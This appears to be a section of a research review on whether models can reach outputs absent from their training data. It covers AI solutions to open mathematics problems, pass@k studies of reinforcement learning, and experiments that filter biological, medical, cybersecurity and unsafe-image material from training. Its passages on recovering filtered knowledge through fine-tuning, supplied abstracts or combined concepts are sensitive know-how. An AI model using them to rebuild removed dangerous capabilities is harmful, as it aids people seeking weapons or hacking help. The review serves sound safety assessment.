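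The wrong solutions were often close to the correct ones, with an average edit distance of 0.13 on a scale where 0 means identical. The models quickly learned to solve problems with the missing pair when those problems made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Either they learned the new pair from very few examples or they already had most of what they needed, as in the experiments of Park and colleagues. The results don't show which, because the researchers didn't test for a hidden capability by adjusting the models' internal states.

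Zhao, Tan and colleagues support their view with a theorem. With high probability, a model's expected error on new problems is at most

training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training data grow

Here B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the new problems differ from the training data, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, so a large Δ allows a model to fail but doesn't imply that it will. If none of the new problems could have appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error.

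The experiments are better evidence, but their training data were extremely uniform. Training on only three pairs of operations does little to push a model towards a general method for combining any two. The models in the study by Zhao, Kaur and colleagues were trained on thousands of varied combinations and transferred some of that skill to new ones. Zhao, Tan and colleagues found similar failures when they fine-tuned two larger models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on their letter puzzles. They acknowledge that artificial puzzles may not capture the variety of natural language, and that their theory is hard to test on commercial models, whose training data are unknown.

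Models also have difficulty with long tasks. Zhao, Tan and colleagues cite work by Shojaee and colleagues in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles passed a certain level of complexity. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues note that Dziri and colleagues tested combination using whole-number multiplication, where one wrong step can spoil the result. If a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently and without correcting mistakes, it completes the task in only 0.6% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90%. A model that is good at every step can therefore still fail at a long task almost every time, and a modest improvement at each step can make it succeed in most attempts.

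## How reliably unseen solutions are reached in reasoning and mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest test of whether a model can reach an output absent from its training data. If a problem was open when training ended, the training data contained no solution unless mathematicians had overlooked one. Experts and computer programs can also check whether the model's solution is correct. AI systems solved many open problems in 2026, which proves that models can reach unseen solutions, but a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. Researchers have measured success rates more closely in smaller models. They disagree about whether training gives a model new solutions or only makes it more likely to find ones it could already produce.

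### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, gives the background. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every such operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. That line is an invariant subspace, and mathematicians use such subspaces to break an operator into simpler parts.

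The problem is whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles still behave much as in ordinary geometry. An operator is bounded if it stretches lengths by no more than some fixed factor. Specifically, the problem is whether every bounded operator maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

By 1973 mathematicians had proved that some kinds of operator on Hilbert spaces have a nontrivial invariant subspace. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without one, but only on Banach spaces, which are more general. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has one, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Enflo posted another argument for the same conclusion in 2023. The training data of a model trained on recent mathematics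 therefore probably contained more claims for this conclusion, which is wrong, than against it.

Anthropic's paper proves that the answer is no. The answer alone would be weak evidence of novelty, since a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The literature lacked both an operator with no invariant subspace and a proof that it has none. The paper builds such an operator as the limit of a sequence of operators. Each operator in the sequence extends a nilpotent operator on a finite-dimensional space, and these spaces grow along the sequence. A nilpotent operator sends every point to zero when applied enough times. The paper then proves by contradiction that the limit has no invariant subspace.

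An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, it had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI about hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with the given one maps it into itself. That result was weaker, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones. OpenAI's construction separated its blocks with projections that commute with the operator, while Claude's construction joins copies of the same block through small perturbations. The proof is thus an unstated conclusion that rests partly on material the model read during the run, as well as on its training data.

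Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, no machine checks that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expanded every definition in the formal statement and found that it does describe the Hilbert-space problem. The audit also rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three separate proof checkers accepted it. The theorem is false without the condition that the subspace be closed, and when the auditors deleted that condition, the proof no longer passed.

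### How many problems, and at what cost

The invariant subspace problem was one of many open problems to be resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, even though a program can search for counterexamples by testing many candidates.

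The best evidence about failures comes from OpenAI, which released results on 372 open problems in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so about 9% led to a published result. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which is normal in research mathematics. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that the model was unreleased and that a single AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt.

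Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, and OpenAI tried each problem once, the cost per result, including failures, was $1,000 to $11,000. One of the most important results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out, did not come from the standard procedure and probably needed far more computing.

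Companies don't always reveal how often their models fail. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

It is harder to measure how new the ideas are. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. But Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A proof can therefore combine known techniques in a new way and still establish something that nobody had been able to prove.

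Most of these results came from unreleased models, but models available to ordinary users have also produced some. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* reports that a mathematician working with Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and that GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open since the 1970s.

Users without a proof checker or an expert may be unable to tell a correct solution from a wrong one. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems whose solutions they had found but, according to The Stack, never published. The organisers tried the problems on AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The Sociable reports that the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, and that two passed expert review. Someone who couldn't tell which two were correct would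 have gained little, and people who seek harmful outputs often have no reliable way to check them.

The research group Epoch AI avoided this difficulty by building a set of open problems that includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's mathematical discoveries to date as an existence proof that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, but says they leave several questions open.

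If OpenAI tried its 4,000 problems again, the model might solve only the same 9% every time. Or each problem might have an elicitation probability, r, of 9%, in which case 31 attempts at each would solve about 95% of them. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated attempts at the same problem, not just a single success rate. Much of the research on smaller models uses repeated attempts.

### Counting successes over many attempts

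The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem, the chance that at least one answer is correct follows from r by the same formula as query cost. Pass@k is the average of that chance over a set of problems.

Researchers use pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts each problem several times and a program scores each attempt by checking its final answer. This training has greatly improved models' results in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from.

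A model with a higher pass@1 than another can have a lower pass@k when k is large. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one problem in 90% of attempts and the other in none. Training has raised its pass@1 from 5% to 45%, but the base model's pass@100 is 99.4%, while the trained model's can't exceed 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using several families of open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these tests, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with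 128 attempts per problem.

A base model could reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, especially with many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Among grade-school problems, 24 of the 25 that the base model had answered correctly had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On a harder competition test, 5 of 6 did, excluding one ambiguous case. Lucky guesses therefore explain few of the base models' successes, though the number of hard problems was very small.

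Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in solutions from models trained with reinforcement learning was already available in the base models, and that this training, as researchers then practised it, didn't extend what the models could solve. They accept that even random typing would produce every solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, but their argument depends on the base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is feasible for a real user.

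### What training adds and loses

A language model gives nearly every text some nonzero probability, so training can't add solutions to its support in the strict sense. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "empirical support", the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Comparing a base model's set with the trained model's shows which questions training added and which it removed.

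The largest comparisons allowed thousands of attempts per question. One trained model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 2,388 questions that its base model could also answer and 48 that the base model could not, but it failed on 175 that the base model could answer. All eight trained models in the study lost more questions than they gained, though sometimes by only a few.

Some of this turnover is due to chance. A question with an r of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 1,000 attempts, so two runs of the same model would also differ on such questions. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and a ratio of 175 to 48 is too lopsided for that.

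Training can make a model much more reliable even when it doesn't expand the set of questions the model can solve. On a difficult graph-colouring task, a trained model was right in 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for its base model, but both models solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%.

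Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same set of problems. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. Further training can therefore enable a model to solve questions that its base model couldn't, at least when the training data include solutions.

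In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when sampled up to 64 times per problem. This supports Yue and colleagues less strongly than it may seem, because the base model was already right in 23.5% of single attempts. A wrong answer under greedy decoding is weak evidence that a model couldn't solve a problem.

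In another small model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early improvement came from learning to put the answer where the grading program checked for it. When they adjusted the base model's internal states to strengthen the features that training had amplified, its score under strict grading rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as the trained model's. Its accuracy under a lenient grader, which ignored format, changed only modestly. But a further 2,000 training steps raised lenient accuracy from 30% to 41%, so longer training also improved the reasoning.

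Format explains less of the gain from reinforcement learning on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 competition problems. Reinforcement learning had raised its single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the full gain.

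The trained model's solutions usually began with the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin this way produced 35% of the gain by itself. But most of the gain came from later choices, and using the base model's own top token at the same positions helped much less. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

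The base model could therefore write nearly all of a successful solution, but it rarely made a few of the decisions the solution depended on. Whether those decisions count as new depends partly on how "new" is defined, since each was a token the base model could have chosen.

### Problems no attempt had solved

The easiest way to show that training can add solutions would be to start with problems that the base model never solves. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collects 41 problems that 11 open models with up to 8 billion parameters all failed to solve in 1,024 attempts per model. The problems cover ordinary high-school mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* includes a problem only if at least one of two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, solved it within two attempts, so the number of attempts a problem needs can differ greatly between models.

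Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that several models trained with reinforcement learning did poorly on the wider set of 181 problems from which the 41 come. This fits the view of Yue and colleagues, but the standard training method has a specific weakness on such problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it with the formula that a common algorithm uses to score attempt i in a group:

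Aᵢ = (rewardᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every attempt in the group fails, each reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When r is 0.001 and each group has 16 attempts, this happens about 98% of the time.

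Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this by giving partial credit. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and created new puzzles, so neither could have been in any model's training data. In one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters had to write programs that recognise a given sequence of colours. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

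Training with a reward only for complete solutions got nowhere. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program handled correctly. This soon stopped helping, and the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely.
2. The reward switched to complete solutions only. For about 450 training steps the success rate stayed below 1%, then it rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

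After training, the model solved every test puzzle within the same 128 attempts. This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make familiar solutions more likely. Nobody showed the model a worked solution, although it earned more partial credit for programs that were closer to correct.

In related experiments with simulated bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of a task and combinations of tasks they had been trained on separately. They did much worse on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as finding the starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

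Cai and colleagues used another method to deal with groups in which every attempt failed. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. The teacher's solutions added information from outside the model, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

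### What a finite number of attempts can show

If a model fails all k attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate r is below about 3/k, but not that r is zero. After 128 failures, r could still be 2.3%, and after 1,024 it could be 0.29%. Sun and colleagues' result gives a tighter limit for the puzzle family as a whole, because the model failed 12,800 times across 100 puzzles. If the attempts were independent, the average r was probably below 0.024%. The base model might still have solved one puzzle in every 10,000 attempts, so the result doesn't rule out that training amplified those rare successes.

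Training that raises r from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 replaces days of computing with a single request, so it hardly matters to a user whether the base model could already reach the solution. But anyone assessing what a determined person could get from the base model needs to know, and a thousand failures are too few to rule out an output that takes 10,000 attempts.

If a base model solves a problem within k attempts, and the solution is sound and not a lucky guess, this proves that the model can solve the problem without further training. It doesn't prove that training can never add anything, since researchers can only compare the problems, budgets and training methods they have tried. A trained model that solves fewer problems than the base model at k = 1,024 may also have become less varied in its answers without reaching any limit on what it could learn.

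All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, because the comparison requires access to both the base model and its trained version. They don't show how much of the 2026 results in mathematics came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

### Ordinary use and the sameness of answers

Most requests have no proof checker to verify the answer, and most users don't ask the same question a thousand times. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own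 output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to choose among its own attempts is a poor substitute for an independent check.

The tasks came from a single organisation, and some research work is hard to grade. Still, the contrast with mathematics is sharp. In a long automated run, a model can discard a failed proof and start again because the checker identifies where the argument fails. Without such feedback, the model often stops at the first plausible answer.

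Asking a model again may not help much if its answers are all alike. *NoveltyBench* (2025) tested 20 leading models on requests with many good answers and found that their answers varied less than those of human writers. Within a family, larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models also give very similar answers to open-ended questions, so switching to another company's model may not produce much that is new.

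Reinforcement learning can add to this sameness. Zhang and colleagues found that 16 solutions to a problem had 15.6 different openings on average when they came from the base model, but only 3.2 when they came from its trained version. Varied wording can also hide similar content. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became less predictable from token to token while their final answers became more alike.

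Unusual outputs are harder to reach when a model's answers are mostly alike. If a model takes the same approach to a problem in 999 of 1,000 attempts, a user who only repeats the request will rarely see another one. Asking for a different approach may be much faster, but a user who doesn't know the alternatives has to rely on the model to suggest them.

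## What models still produce after harmful material is removed from training

Researchers can test the filtering argument by removing a kind of material from the training corpus, training a model on the rest and measuring what it can still do. Some filtered models do no better than guessing on the removed subject, while others produce the unwanted output within a dozen attempts.

Whether a model can still produce an output after filtering may depend on the kind of output. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as the birthday of a minor poet, from texts that never mention it, so removing every mention should prevent the model from learning it. A model trained without pictures of children wearing glasses should still be able to produce one if other pictures show children and glasses separately. It should also still learn general skills such as programming, because harmless examples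 teach them too.

Most of the experiments use a harmless substitute for the dangerous subject, since tests with the real material would be risky or illegal. The results apply to the dangerous subject only to the extent that the substitute resembles it.

### Removing specific facts

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* tried to keep language models from learning about biology that is relevant to biological weapons. The filter had two stages:

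1. A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A smaller model, trained to recognise such documents, reviewed the flagged ones and returned the harmless ones to the corpus.

The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included more instructional and specialised text. For one model they used only the keyword search, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of the corpus and 9.36% in the last part. For another they used both stages on the last part, which removed only 4.96% of it. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

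The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The original set is a poor measure because a program that always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, and the researchers trained their models only until the models scored about 50%. They made two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

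The filtered models scored at about the level of chance when they rated each answer separately. When the prompt listed the options together, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal states on a chosen subject. Tests of other subjects showed no loss from filtering.

A side experiment shows that multiple-choice scores can mislead. The researchers had a language model rewrite documents on the subject to contain false information. Training the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores, when it should have lowered them. The researchers suspect that the false documents exposed the models to the subject's concepts, which helped them guess. A slightly raised score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the facts.

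Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for harmful material. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. For some models, they removed whole medical documents from the training data. For others, they used a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical and replaced each marked token with a placeholder. This could remove a remark about salmonella from an article about hydroponic farming, for example, and leave the rest intact.

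The effect of filtering can be expressed as a compute slowdown. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The 7,000-fold figure must be an extrapolation, because the training compute of the models studied varied only about 100-fold. It is safer to conclude that the largest token-filtered model predicted medical text worse than even the smallest unfiltered one.

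On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. When they answered health questions in their own words, token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct. The models still used medical words when a question contained them, but almost always wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models could still write fluent sentences about medicine, but they lacked the knowledge that makes true sentences more probable than false ones.

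### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtering training data removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use information in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new questions about the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made a filtered model worse at using the abstract, but no safeguard in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

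This result is consistent with the claim that filtered facts disappear, because the prompt supplied the facts. But it matters in practice because many products give the model a search tool, so the user doesn't have to find the text.

The researchers argue that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would probably add little. This argument is convincing when one page contains the answer, but less so when someone must find, understand and combine dozens of documents, since a capable model could do much of that work.

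### What fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning is a stricter test of whether knowledge is gone, because a model that relearns a subject from very little text probably already contained most of that knowledge.

By this test, the models in *Deep Ignorance* had learned little about the removed subject. They substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone most earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

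The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, so computing power is not a serious obstacle. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000. A user who has to assemble expert material on that scale is supplying much of the knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtered models recover much faster. They also used medicine as their substitute subject, with models of up to about a billion parameters. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made strongly medical text less probable, which they call suppression.

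They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives their results for the largest models. The middle column shows how much worse each model was before fine-tuning than the unfiltered one at predicting correct answers to medical questions.

| Method | Added error on medical questions | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
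|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Given enough fine-tuning, every model caught up. The model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and the model with suppression needed about 20 times as many. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on 3,000 times as much text as the model with filtering alone needed.

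The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with specific questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a biomedical paper. Next-token prediction depends on vocabulary, grammar and the layout of papers as well as on facts. The comparison also favours the fine-tuned models, because they were fine-tuned on PubMed papers and the unfiltered model was not. A text the length of a novel can teach a model how such papers are written, but it covers very little of medicine. The quick recovery therefore shows that a model easily relearns the general features of a subject, but it is much weaker evidence that the model easily relearns the facts.

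The table also shows that a model's performance before fine-tuning can be a misleading guide to how quickly it will relearn. The model with unlearning was the worst at medical questions, yet during fine-tuning it caught up almost as quickly as the model with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi also tested a variant of suppression in which the ordinary and suppressing steps shared the running averages that guide each adjustment of the parameters. This damaged medical predictions far more, but nearly all the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. In both cases the model seems to have kept much of what it needed and lost only the ability to use it.

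How the methods compare also depends on the experiment. Rathi and Radford found that, at 1.8 billion parameters, a model with token filtering needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as a model with unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only about 1.5. One reason may be that they applied unlearning to a model trained on a corpus they had already filtered.

### Combining the parts that remain

The controlled experiments on combining concepts used image generators. Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children from the training data and tested whether the resulting models could still produce a child wearing glasses, a harmless combination of two concepts.

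The best of more than 20 automated methods tested for detecting children in pictures and captions found 94% of them. Image generators often train on billions of pictures, so a filter that missed 6% of the children would leave millions of pictures of them in the training data.

After filtering, a user could still get a picture of a child wearing glasses with high probability in at most 12 prompts. If "high probability" means 95%, needing 12 prompts corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per prompt. The children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, so a user who wanted a young child would have needed more attempts than one who would accept a teenager.

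Fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children brought the number of prompts back to about that of an unfiltered model and reduced the age difference to two years. Fine-tuning could reintroduce the concept even after perfect filtering, because the new pictures supplied the missing part and the model only had to combine it with what it had already learned.

Removing every example of one part of a combination from the training data can stop a model from producing that combination when prompted. Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers removed all pictures of people from a training set and then couldn't get the resulting model to draw people at all. But such a model is also useless for harmless pictures of people. Even the narrower filter for children had side effects, such as making it harder to get pictures of playgrounds.

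The imperfect filter left some images of children in the training data, so the results with glasses are not a pure test of combination. They do show that a few remaining examples of one part can be enough for a model to combine it with another. Shao and colleagues similarly found that a small number of translated documents restored most of a language model's ability to translate.

### How the share of unsafe images matters

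Creţu and colleagues filtered out one concept, whereas Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, varied the overall share of unsafe pictures. They trained the same image generator on corpora in which a classifier had labelled between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures as unsafe. The labels covered nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate, weapons and disasters. Each model generated pictures for 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures. The table shows how many of these pictures the classifier labelled as unsafe for the models trained on about 8 million pictures.

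| Unsafe training pictures | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The overall figures are high because nine out of ten prompts were adversarial, so they don't measure how often ordinary users see unsafe pictures. With harmless prompts, about 1% of pictures counted as unsafe, whatever the training data contained. A developer who tested only with harmless prompts would have concluded that filtering made no difference.

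Removing the unsafe pictures from training reduced the rate of unsafe outputs under adversarial prompts by only about a third, from 28.2% for the model trained on 5% unsafe pictures to 18.3%. Standard measures of picture quality showed no systematic loss.

The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a corpus of 1 million instead of 8 million, the overall rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Doubling the training length at a fixed share barely changed the rate.

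### Why filtered models still draw unsafe pictures

A model trained without any pictures labelled unsafe still produced unsafe pictures in 16.6% of cases. Friedrich and colleagues considered several explanations, and more than one may be right.

The filter could have missed some unsafe pictures, so the researchers retrained the model on only the pictures that four different classifiers all considered safe. This removed another 14.7% of the corpus, but the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. In the original filtered corpus, 1.0% of the pictures had been called unsafe by at least two of the other three classifiers. Raising the unsafe share from 0% to 1.2% added about four percentage points to the rate, so a leftover 1.0% could plausibly account for the three points that the stricter filter removed. It could hardly account for the remaining 13.6, unless all four classifiers missed the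 same kinds of picture.

Classifiers can also mislabel the output. Depending on the classifier, the share of unsafe pictures from the filtered model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. The low rate for harmless prompts suggests that false alarms are rare for ordinary pictures, but adversarial prompts probably lead to more borderline pictures, which classifiers are more likely to mislabel. The exact share of unsafe pictures that the filtered model still produces is therefore uncertain. With all four classifiers, however, more unsafe training data led to more output being labeled unsafe.

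Some of the knowledge could have come from outside the filtered corpus. An image generator uses a text encoder, a separate program that turns the prompt into numbers. In this experiment, other developers had already trained the encoder on their own data, so it can represent the meaning of words whose pictures the filter removed. The filtered model's rate of unsafe pictures was 14.7% with a common encoder called CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version trained to ignore unsafe meanings. The encoder contributes, but about two thirds of the unsafe pictures remained. Friedrich and colleagues also tried removing the component of the encoder's output that represents unsafe content, but this didn't lower the rate.

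The remaining explanation is that the model combines safe elements into unsafe pictures. A picture of a burning house counts as a disaster, but a model could assemble it from harmless pictures of houses and campfires. Friedrich and colleagues reach this explanation largely by ruling out the others, and they didn't trace particular unsafe pictures to safe parts. Two further results fit it. A model trained on real photographs that had passed the filter produced more unsafe pictures, 23.1%, so unsafe output after filtering isn't limited to models trained on the computer-generated pictures in the main corpus. When they fine-tuned the filtered model on attractive, entirely safe pictures, its rate of unsafe pictures rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the model became better at drawing in general, which also made its unsafe pictures more recognisable.

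### General skills and tendencies

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks to try to limit the model's hacking ability, but kept general programming material.

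Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new training therefore raised the score by 57 points with the security data and by 48 points without it, so about five sixths of the improvement didn't depend on that data.

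The drop may be somewhat larger than it looks, because the model had three attempts at each task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. Even so, a model that succeeds in about two in five attempts is still very useful to an attacker.

These figures fit the idea that general skills survive filtering. Finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same understanding as writing or repairing one, and a company that wants a good programming model can't remove that understanding. But the comparison doesn't test filtering from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier reports that the company removed material only in the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro started with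 whatever K3 had already learned about security. A cleaner test would remove the security material before pretraining, as *Deep Ignorance* did with biology.

Filtering has also worked poorly against broad tendencies such as toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two studies that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models from one of these studies, *Safety Pretraining*, and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

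This is to be expected if a tendency needs no special knowledge. A model that knows ordinary words and has read arguments can write an insult, even if its training data contains few insults. The two studies also suggested that a model may need to see harmful text in training to recognise and reject it.

Rathi and Radford found no such disadvantage for medical knowledge. When they trained models to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. They attribute this to the model only having to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The token-filtered model could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but it was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The document-filtered model did much worse at refusal training, refusing ordinary requests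 nearly as often as medical ones.

### Where the distinction is uncertain

The experiments on facts used language models and those on combinations used image generators, so the contrast between their results could come partly from the medium rather than the kind of output. Friedrich and colleagues' results help separate the two because they cover several categories within one experiment. Nudity and sexual content in the models' pictures closely followed the share of unsafe training pictures, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs training pictures of nudity to depict it, whereas whether a scene is humiliating depends on its context.

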